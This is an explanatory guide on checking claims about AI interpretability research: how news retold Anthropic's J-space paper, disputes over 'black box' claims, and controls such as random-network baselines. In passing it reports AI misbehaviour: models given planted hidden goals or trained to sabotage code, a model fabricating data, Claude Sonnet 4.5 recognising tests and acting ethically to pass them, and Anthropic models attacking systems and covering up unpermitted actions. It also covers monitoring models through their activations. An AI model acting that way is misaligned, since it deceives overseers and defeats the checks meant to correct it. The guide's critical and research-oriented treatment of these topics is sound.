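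Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this study. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and developers have released several generations since, so the rates may not apply to current models. An organisation can check its preferred model by asking it to summarise a few papers that a staff member knows well, then marking every place where the summary makes a broader claim than the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

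### The J-space announcement in the news

Anthropic published its J-space paper on 6 July 2026 with a plain-language post, a video and messages on X. Within a day, news sites had covered it for very different readers. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* is a short news item. *Anthropic Releases Paper About Claude's Mental 'Workspace.' Don't Read It Uncritically* (Pearl, 2026) is a sceptical piece for Gizmodo. The consumer technology site Tom's Guide ran *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*. In August, Bergmann explained the research to IBM's business readers.

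The table tracks five caveats through this coverage. The columns for Anthropic, Axios and Gizmodo cover the full text. The IBM column covers only the introduction and the Tom's Guide column only the headline, which are what a hurried reader sees first.

| Caveat | Anthropic's post | Axios | Pearl, Gizmodo | Bergmann, IBM (introduction) | Tom's Guide (headline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiments don't show that Claude feels anything | Yes, near the start and again near the end | Yes, in the second paragraph | Yes, as a quotation | Yes, as a quotation | No |
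| The J-space is a small share of the model's activity | Yes, "less than a tenth" | Yes, without a figure | No | Partly, "a subset" | No |
| The J-lens identifies only concepts that are single tokens | Yes, once, near the end | No | No | No | No |
| Some examples come from models built to misbehave | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The J-lens is an imperfect tool | Yes, twice | No | No | No | No |

No headline has room for five caveats, and an article needs a caveat only if it makes the matching claim. Pearl's article doesn't report the experiment on a model trained to sabotage code, so it doesn't need to explain where that model came from. Still, all three articles included the caveat about feelings, while none mentioned the tool's limits in the parts compared here. Consciousness makes a better story, but a company considering J-lens monitoring needs the other caveats more.

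IBM's standfirst, the line under the headline, promises that the research lets us understand how language models "think" and "when we can trust them". Neither Anthropic's post nor the paper promises this. Further down the article, Bergmann more carefully calls the J-space a "mathematical approximation" of a model's working memory. Editors often write the headlines and standfirsts, so a reader should not judge an article by those lines alone, or quote only them.

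Leaving out a few words can change a claim's meaning. Anthropic writes that the J-lens can catch Claude noticing a test, fabricating data "or pursuing a hidden goal that we planted during training". In the summary under the headline of *Inside Claude's Hidden Mind*, on the news site Forkast, Park gives nearly the same list but writes only that Claude "pursues hidden goals". Without "that we planted during training", a test on a deliberately corrupted model sounds like a discovery about the product on sale. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the whole list as staged, because the fabricated data came from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model nobody had trained to cheat for the test.

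Other strong phrases came straight from Anthropic. The Tom's Guide headline quotes the company's video, then says that Claude "created its own brain space that emerged on its own without programming". Anthropic had written that the J-space "wasn't designed or programmed by us" and emerged during training. That is accurate, but it is also true of almost every other mechanism inside a language model. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake a routine fact about neural networks for a sign of independence.

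The word "mind" in the headline of Tahir (2026), *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, likewise has a precedent in Anthropic's post, which refers to "how Claude's mind works". But Tahir writes that when Claude thinks, it does not reveal those thoughts in its responses. This contradicts the first property Anthropic lists for the J-space, that Claude can report what is in it when asked.

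Retelling doesn't always make a claim less accurate. InternetUA's *Claude знайшов власний "простір для роздумів"* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits Axios, restored the "less than a tenth" figure that Axios had left out. But it also put part of the story under a subheading that translates as "AI thinks like a human", which can leave readers with the wrong impression even when the text includes the right caveats.

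The number of articles about a claim is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Paul, Weiss' *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, a podcast from a large law firm, lists two sources, Anthropic's paper and IBM's explainer of that paper. A lawyer who has read Axios and IBM's explainer and listened to the podcast has come across the same experiments three times but has no additional evidence that they are right. The partial replication by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adds more evidence than any number of retellings.

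The paper warns that a harmful behaviour could become automatic and bypass the J-space, but this important caveat never reached the journalists. Anthropic's post explains that much of Claude's processing is automatic but does not apply the point to monitoring. On monitoring, it says only that the tool is imperfect and that the company is optimistic about catching problems that other monitoring misses. A journalist working from the post could report every caveat in it and still not mention this one. As in the health studies, the first place to check whether a caveat has been dropped is the organisation's own summary.

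### Whether the brain comparison was publicity

Pearl mainly complains that Anthropic is "stacking the deck a bit" with its wording, so that passive readers will think researchers have found consciousness or something close to it. One message on X described Claude as performing reasoning steps "in its head", and the narrator of the video said the model "couldn't help itself". Pearl points out that telling a model to hop on one foot would also change its internal processing, but wouldn't show that it has feet. The article ends with doubt that humanity has invented a new kind of consciousness "just in time for an IPO", a reference to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

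Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. The count alone is weak evidence of a publicity campaign, because a paper that tests a theory of conscious access can hardly avoid the word. But concern about such language predates this announcement. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language-technology researchers who talk to journalists, lists cognitive terminology first among its three main challenges.

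Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that much AI hype begins with researchers. Funders reward bold claims, and researchers who don't fully understand their own systems describe them in loose or humanlike terms. Thais cites AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose developers wrote that it worked "without human knowledge", although they had built it with an understanding of the game's rules and aims. Thais offers examples and reasoning but doesn't measure how often this happens.

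The argument for the comparison is that it guided the research. Global workspace theory implies that information in a workspace can be reported, controlled on request, used in reasoning and shared between tasks, while routine processing carries on without the workspace. Anthropic built its experiments around these five properties, some of which could have been absent. The post also describes differences from the brain. For example, people think in images, sounds and planned movements as well as words, while the J-space consists almost entirely of words.

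In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, took the comparison seriously enough to propose further tests of it. They also report several rounds of exchange with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the paper that made the comparison was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They are among the people best qualified to judge the comparison, but they have an interest in their theory's success, and after these exchanges they were no longer complete outsiders.

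Anthropic may have a commercial reason for the comparison as well as a good scientific one, and readers can't tell from the text. They can check how much of a claim still holds without mental terms such as "notice". Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". In the experiment, researchers told the model not to think about something. The concept was less active than when they told the model to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it, and words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared beside it on the J-lens list. The claim that the model noticed its own failure is an interpretation of these observations, and an organisation that plans to rely on a model's self-monitoring would need separate evidence for it.

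### How 1% of a model's features became 99% of every decision

Retelling can also understate a research result. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found features inside Claude, including ones for deception, insecure code and the Golden Gate Bridge. People often remember the work as "Golden Gate Claude". *The Glass Box Paradox* (Farahany, 2025), a published class from a Duke University course on AI law, uses it to explain why AI systems are hard to make transparent.

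Farahany first writes that the researchers "only mapped 1% of Claude's features". A few lines later, Farahany concludes that for an AI system that rejects a job application, "99% of its decision-making is unknowable", and that an insurer's pricing system is "99% black box". The 1% later becomes a share of "Claude's brain" and, in the closing summary, of "how AI works", so the same number has four different meanings.

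In the first version, the 1% is a share of the features in one company's model. Researchers can't count features they haven't found, so the percentage depends on an estimate of the total. It means little unless the reader knows how the researchers made that estimate and which model and layers it covers. The 1% comes from a lecture, so until someone has found those details in Anthropic's own publication, a board paper or consultation response shouldn't present it as something Anthropic measured.

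The conclusion about hiring and insurance would not follow even if the 1% were exact, because the share of features mapped doesn't measure how much of a decision is understood. Most features have no bearing on any particular case. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is unlikely to affect a loan decision. The mapped 1% could include most of the features that matter to one decision and none that matter to another.

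The figure describes how far one method had got by 2024. Showing that the unmapped part is unknowable would take a different kind of argument. The figure also applies only to Claude, and an employer or insurer may use a much simpler model, such as a small decision tree.

Counterfactual explanations don't need a map of the features. Farahany's own scale of transparency includes them, at a level where an applicant can ask whether $10,000 more in income would have changed the result. Farahany says almost no company offers this because it "would reveal the secret sauce". A regulator or a customer can challenge that commercial obstacle, but a claim that 99% of the decision is unknowable suggests there is no point in trying.

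The class rightly points out that the explanations companies put together afterwards can be clear but wrong, which is a good reason to test them. In one invented case, a bank tells a mortgage applicant that late payments accounted for 40% of its refusal, although the applicant has never paid late. Farahany goes further and describes a US bill on explaining federal agencies' AI decisions as an attempt to "mandate the impossible". A legislator who accepted that because of the 1% figure might give up a requirement that agencies could partly meet.

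### Tracing a claim in half an hour

A reader with no technical training can trace most claims far enough to see whether they can support a decision. The times below are rough estimates.

1. Copy out the exact sentence that the decision depends on (two minutes). Mark the verb and the system it describes. "Claude", "language models" and "AI" are different claims, and so are "is linked to" and "causes".
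2. Find where the sentence came from (five minutes). Follow the links, or search for a distinctive number or quotation. If several articles lead back to the same company post, count them as one source. Note whether any of them quotes someone who is independent of the company.
3. Read the company's post, including the end (eight minutes). Anthropic mentioned the single-token limit only in its closing paragraphs. Searching for words such as "only", "imperfect", "trained to" and "approximately" often finds the conditions on a claim.
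4. Open the paper and look for the experiment behind the sentence (twelve minutes). The abstract, the section on limitations and the relevant figure are usually enough. Write down which model the researchers tested, how many trials they ran, how often the result occurred and what they compared it with. If outside experts have published comments, look up what they say about this particular claim.
5. Rewrite the sentence with those details and ask whether the decision still follows (three minutes).

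A language model can speed up the third and fourth steps if the reader asks it for exact quotations and then finds each one in the original document. This catches invented quotations but not limitations the model left out, so the reader still has to look at the limitations section.

The statement that Claude "pursues hidden goals" can be traced from Forkast to Anthropic's post, which explains that the company planted the goal. The statement could be rewritten as "When researchers trained a model to sabotage code, the J-lens showed words such as 'fraud' and 'secretly' even on ordinary coding requests." This result could be a reason for a company to ask Anthropic whether it runs the same check on the models it sells, and how often the check misses a planted fault or raises a false alarm. It gives the company no reason to stop using Claude.

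The search for a paper may fail before the half hour is up. A supplier may refuse to name the study, for example, or a percentage may appear in many places with no explanation of what it measures. The person preparing the summary should then write "source not found" beside the claim, so that people at the meeting don't mistake it for a research result.

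## Check sweeping statements about the whole field

Some claims are too general to trace back to one experiment. Legislators and board members hear that researchers have opened the "black box", meaning a system whose workings people can't see or follow. They also hear that nobody understands AI systems at all. The first claim can make safety rules that assume opaque models look unnecessary, while the second can make it seem pointless to ask a company to explain its system.

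### What Andreessen Horowitz told two governments

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote to President Biden. The firm noted that advocates of AI safety guidelines often describe models as black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", which anyone can download and run.

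The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did others, including the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The firm used the same sentence in written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made the claim at a US Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. In his written statement for the forum, Casado (2023) criticised people who predict that AI will end humanity for offering "minimal or no data".

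Researchers who study model internals rejected the claim about black boxes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Casado admitted when pressed that the statement wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect", but said he didn't "care much about that issue" and had not proofread the letter before signing. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

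Yudkowsky and Soares want much stricter limits on AI than Andreessen Horowitz does, so they have a reason to make the firm look bad. But the admissions they report came from people who made or signed the claim, so the claim is hard to defend as a difference of opinion.

A reader didn't need technical knowledge to be suspicious of the sentence. "Resolved" implies that researchers have a complete account of how models work. That kind of claim needs the most evidence, yet the firm named no study, method or model. The signatures added less support than they seemed to, because a person who signs a letter endorses its general aim and, as Carmack's explanation shows, may not have checked each statement in it.

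Official publication didn't make the claim better supported either. Parliament publishes the evidence witnesses submit, and a later document can cite it in a way that looks like a parliamentary finding. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) gave its own conclusions in a separate report. The US Senate likewise published the forum statements together. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Casado's alongside those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who cites one of these statements should attribute it to the witness rather than the Senate.

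The firm also confuses access with understanding in its point about open-source models. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?*, a commentary on the Lords report, objects that publishing a model's parameters "does not demystify" its decisions. Outsiders benefit from being able to download a model and run their own experiments on it, but they start with the same unlabelled numbers as the developer.

### Whether the laboratories' publicity is to blame

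In May 2024, responding to the paper behind "Golden Gate Claude", the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to such beliefs and seemed to have led to the claim in the policy memo. About two weeks earlier, Casper had listed ten things the paper might achieve, and judged that it had achieved three. Casper called the paper "full of brilliant experiments" but said it didn't show that the method was better than existing ways of finding and fixing faults in a model. Casper was also beginning to suspect "safety washing", in which a company uses safety research mainly to improve its image.

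One reader replied that Andreessen Horowitz was to blame. Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to be done. Chris Olah, who led the work, had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", and the researchers wrote in the paper that they were unsure whether their measurements captured what mattered. Another reader accused the firm of lying to governments rather than being misled by hype.

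Casper accepted that these points were "basically fair" but still thought the misconception had to come from somewhere. Casper gave "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" as an example of a sentence that encourages it. Specialists will read this to mean that people can describe many of the patterns the method finds, but a newcomer could easily take it to mean that large models are now interpretable.

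Casper's explanation, that Anthropic's publicity led to the claim in the letter to Biden, is possible but unproven. The paper he reviewed came out after the letter, so it can't have prompted it. An earlier Anthropic paper appeared in October 2023, shortly before the letter, but it examined only a small, one-layer language model, and nobody has shown that the firm behind the letter relied on it. Even if everything in the October paper were correct, it gave no basis for writing "resolved".

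### What people mean when they say nobody understands AI

Experts often say that nobody understands AI, but they don't often say that researchers have solved the problem. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In late 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team opened its web page by saying of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". But in 2026 Anthropic described having techniques "that allow us to understand models' inner workings in plain language", so a lobbyist could quote the company in support of either extreme.

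These statements conflict less than they appear to, because people use "understand" for several different things.

| What a speaker may mean by "understand" | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Know how the developer built and trained the model | The developer knows, but may keep it secret |
| See the calculations behind an output | Anyone with full access to the model can record them |
| Know what an internal pattern responds to | Researchers can describe many patterns, but disagree about how good the descriptions are |
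| Explain why the model gave a particular answer | Researchers have partial explanations for some short tasks and some incidents |
| Predict how the model will behave in any situation | Nobody can do this |

Yudkowsky and Soares say experts do not understand AI, and they set a high standard for understanding. They compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it, which no one can do for a large language model.

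Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which researchers found the cause of a mistake and fixed it. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research organisation Transluce had collected data on which texts most strongly activated each part of a small Llama model, and trained another model to summarise the results in English. When the Llama model got the question wrong, some of its strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

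Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares compare it to climbing one foot up a thousand-foot mountain. The demonstration concerned a single error in a small model, and a programmer could have fixed the same error in ordinary software in minutes. A board member who had heard only that "nobody understands these systems" would still be surprised that it was possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They also write that it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, and say they didn't calculate this. Such numbers show how pessimistic an expert is. There is no agreed unit of understanding, so repeating them as measurements would be the same mistake as in the briefing that turned 1% of Claude's features into 99% of every decision.

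### When "black box" becomes an excuse

Bowman warns that critics who underclaim lose credibility, and this applies whether they want stricter rules or none. A legislator who hears a witness say that AI is completely unknowable, and then watches something like the Transluce demonstration, may dismiss the witness's other warnings, including any that are sound.

Underclaims can also be convenient for companies. A supplier that calls its system a "black box" may mean that nobody knows how it works, that the company won't tell outsiders, or some of each. A useful reply is to ask which part the supplier can't explain, and whether anyone at the company or the original developer could.

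A company can answer many important questions about an AI system without interpreting its neural network. It can say what it tested the system on, how often the system was wrong and for which groups of people, what information the system receives, and who can overrule it. It can change one fact in an application and see whether the decision changes. It can also say whether the developer monitors the model's internals and, if so, how often that monitoring misses problems. Some laws require reasons for a decision, however complicated the technology is.

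Rejecting every "we don't know" is the opposite mistake. A company under pressure to explain something it doesn't understand may produce a plausible story, like the hypothetical bank that blamed late payments an applicant had never made. A customer or regulator can accept a company's honest admission that it doesn't know how its system works and still insist on test results. If the results are poor, or the company refuses to share them, the customer has a good reason not to use the system, whether or not anyone can explain it.

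### Two laboratories change direction

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, or working out the full mechanism of a neural network. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they help solve them.

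The team gave both disappointing results and new opportunities as reasons. Progress towards full explanations had been slower than it had hoped, and near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long reasoning and multi-step tasks. The team had also made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after weak results on practical tasks. But newer models showed behaviour worth investigating, including signs of scheming and of noticing when they were being tested.

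Its main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, its rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found an internal pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

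Google DeepMind's team concludes that a very incomplete understanding can be enough to do something important. Here it stopped a company from treating a perfect score as proof of good behaviour. But the fix was only partial, so 8% isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Researchers doing this kind of work also have to check that removing the pattern didn't itself cause the bad behaviour.

News of such a change can sound like defeat. Wiblin introduced his 2025 interview with Nanda, published by 80,000 Hours, by warning that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda said that probes were a "really boring technique" that actually worked, and called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. The warning might reasonably lead a research funder to stop paying for attempts to explain entire models, but it would be a poor reason for a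 company to reject a developer's probe results.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research.

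Other ways of monitoring models may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, overseers will need tools that read activations.

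Anthropic's models have attacked other people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Its interpretability team now helps investigate what a model was "thinking" in such cases and what in its situation influenced its decisions. A developer that does this can't credibly tell a regulator that nothing about a model's behaviour can be explained. The regulator should still ask how sure the investigators are, because Anthropic is investigating its own product.

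### The argument that neurons are already legible

While these teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata became more optimistic. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in modern models. Cammarata helped develop the field's early methods at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

The essay is about a long-standing problem in the field, which is that many neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. The most famous example, a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers came to believe that a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of neurons, an idea called superposition. If they are right, they have to separate these concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders are one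 way to try.

Cammarata, one of the people who originally made this case, now believes they misread the evidence. In Cammarata's new account, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, and ordinary design flaws made the final layer of InceptionV1 confusing. When Cammarata trained a version with an improved design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

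The evidence for language models is more tentative. From preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from one another. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

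Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. What counts as one job matters because an imaginative reader can connect almost any two things. A description is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's written description, another AI model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired, although they tried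 this only where the neuron was strongly active. They also acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

These results give Cammarata's argument some evidence, but they come from the same company, and Cammarata is one of the five authors. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His interest shows that the research may be valuable to OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that the research is correct.

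Outside researchers have been less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the dispute, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. In a separate response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work and expected some of it to transfer, but pointed out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

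Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are estimates of different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that one must be badly wrong. Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have a job that people can describe, while Hilton is judging how much of the whole mechanism people understand. Someone could know the job title of nearly every employee in a large company and still have no idea how it decided to close a factory. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

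The essay also shows why old figures can mislead. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure progress, because it reflects new models, better tools and different definitions. But anyone who cites the 2023 result as a fact about today's models repeats the mistake Bowman found in papers that cited the 2017 reading test.

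### A sentence a briefing can use

A briefing often has room for only one sentence on the state of the field. This one is consistent with the evidence on both sides:

> As of December 2026, researchers can identify some of the internal patterns that affect how AI models behave, and can sometimes change the behaviour by changing those patterns. But they can't fully explain how a large model works or show from its internals alone that it is safe.

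Cammarata might find this too gloomy and Yudkowsky might find it too generous, but neither has published evidence against any part of it. Its date matters because the first half could soon be outdated. The last part follows from a limit Nanda has described. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A developer that finds a planned deception inside a model has learned something important, but a developer that finds nothing may have missed one.

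A statement about the whole field can't settle a decision about a particular product. If a hospital wants to buy a diagnostic system, its briefing should also include what the supplier has examined in that system and what it found. If the supplier has examined nothing, the briefing should say so, even if researchers have made impressive progress on other models.

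## Ask whether the evidence could have come out otherwise

A supplier that has examined its model can usually show some result, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of features with sensible names. A hospital manager can't check the mathematics behind a heat map, but can ask whether the supplier would have got much the same one if its claim were false. If so, the heat map is no evidence for the claim.

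Researchers can check whether the evidence could have come out otherwise by running the method on a network that has learned nothing, comparing it with a simpler method, counting every case instead of showing only the best ones, and having someone else repeat the work. Each of these tests has cast doubt on some well-known interpretability findings.

### Would the method also explain an untrained network?

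In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many small spots, and if researchers test them all without allowing for the number of tests, some will appear to respond by chance.

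Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers can make similar false discoveries. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is a neural network with random parameters. It has the same layers as a trained model and does the same kind of arithmetic, but it has learned nothing. If a method produces a convincing explanation of this network, a convincing explanation of the trained model is much weaker evidence of how that model works.

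Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps could still look plausible after the model's parameters had been replaced with random ones, as Méloux and colleagues recount. Suppose a map highlights the edge of a lung in an X-ray, and a doctor concludes that the model has learned to use that area. If the highlight remains after the parameters are randomized, it reflects the X-ray or the mapping method rather than anything the model learned.

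Probes have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do clearly better than the same kind of probe trained on 20 copies of BERT with random parameters. Their accuracy therefore would not support a salesperson's claim that the model understands sentiment.

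A probe can identify bad reviews even from a random network, because the network still turns words into numbers in a consistent way. Some trace of a word like "awful" survives in those numbers. The probe learns from its own training examples that this trace goes with bad reviews, so the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe and not in the model.

The comparison comes down to counting:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

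B is the number of random copies, and k is how many of them did at least as well as the trained model. A low p means a random network would rarely match the result. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a layer meets the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. Failing such a strict test doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

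Some findings survive the control. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, still did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though this margin was much smaller than their margin over a simple guess. A third experiment tested whether a small model represents where places are in the world, and the model's final layers did better than random ones. Some of the geography was already present in the numbers the model assigns to each token before the first layer.

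*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. The researchers compared language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to randomised copies of each. An AI model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each description to identify the text that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the randomised copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore distinguished language from noise, but often didn't show whether the model had learned anything.

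The features themselves did differ. In the random copies, they mostly responded to one token or a few, whichever layer they came from. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract concepts. Descriptions such as "the word 'bank'" and "financial risk" could both be accurate and score highly, but only the second suggests that a model has learned something about finance. The gap between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference.

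A newer experiment randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set parts of their autoencoders to random values and restricted how far training could change them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

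The closest match on editing came from a random autoencoder whose patterns could still shift somewhat during training. When the patterns stayed completely random, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, so saying that random autoencoders work just as well would overstate the result. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the usual scores, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

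Researchers tested autoencoders on artificial data containing 3,200 features they had put there themselves. In the more realistic version of this test, four leading designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so a supplier who reports that its tool "explains 71% of the model's activity" has not shown that the tool found the concepts the model uses.

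Interventions also need controls. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that one family of intervention methods can produce explanations of random networks. A useful control is a different edit of similar size. For example, Anthropic compared swapping the part of a concept's pattern inside the J-space with swapping the part outside it.

### Does something simpler work as well?

A method can detect something real and still be a poor choice if a simpler method, which researchers call a baseline, does the job better.

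In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison that helped persuade their team to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. They also included harmless tasks with alarming text, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

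The baseline was an ordinary probe trained on all the activations in one layer. On the new kinds of prompt it scored 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did much worse, even on the examples used to train it. One with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but was less reliable on new ones. The researchers had expected the feature-based detectors to do better on new prompts, because using a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

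The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating the two groups of prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders.

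*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods can find such flaws too. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly "were initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, and a supplier has even less reason to look hard for a baseline that beats its own product.

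The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed with how Google DeepMind's team interpreted its experiment. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the ordinary probe, because the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Nanda replied that the team had changed its mind because of several disappointing results, not just this one, and that a useful tool ought to work for something as important as harmful intent.

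Sparse autoencoders can be useful for discovery. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of the problem, so a company has to know what it is looking for. A bank that wants to flag requests for help with fraud should probably start with a probe. A developer trying to work out why its model behaves strangely may have no examples to train a probe on, and could learn more from a sparse autoencoder's list of active features.

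*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two open models from Google, using 500 concepts. One task was to detect a concept in a text. The other was steering, which means changing a model's behaviour, here to make it work the concept into its answers. An AI judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean, an average that is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's question therefore scores zero.

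| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap way of retraining a model | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means: average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |
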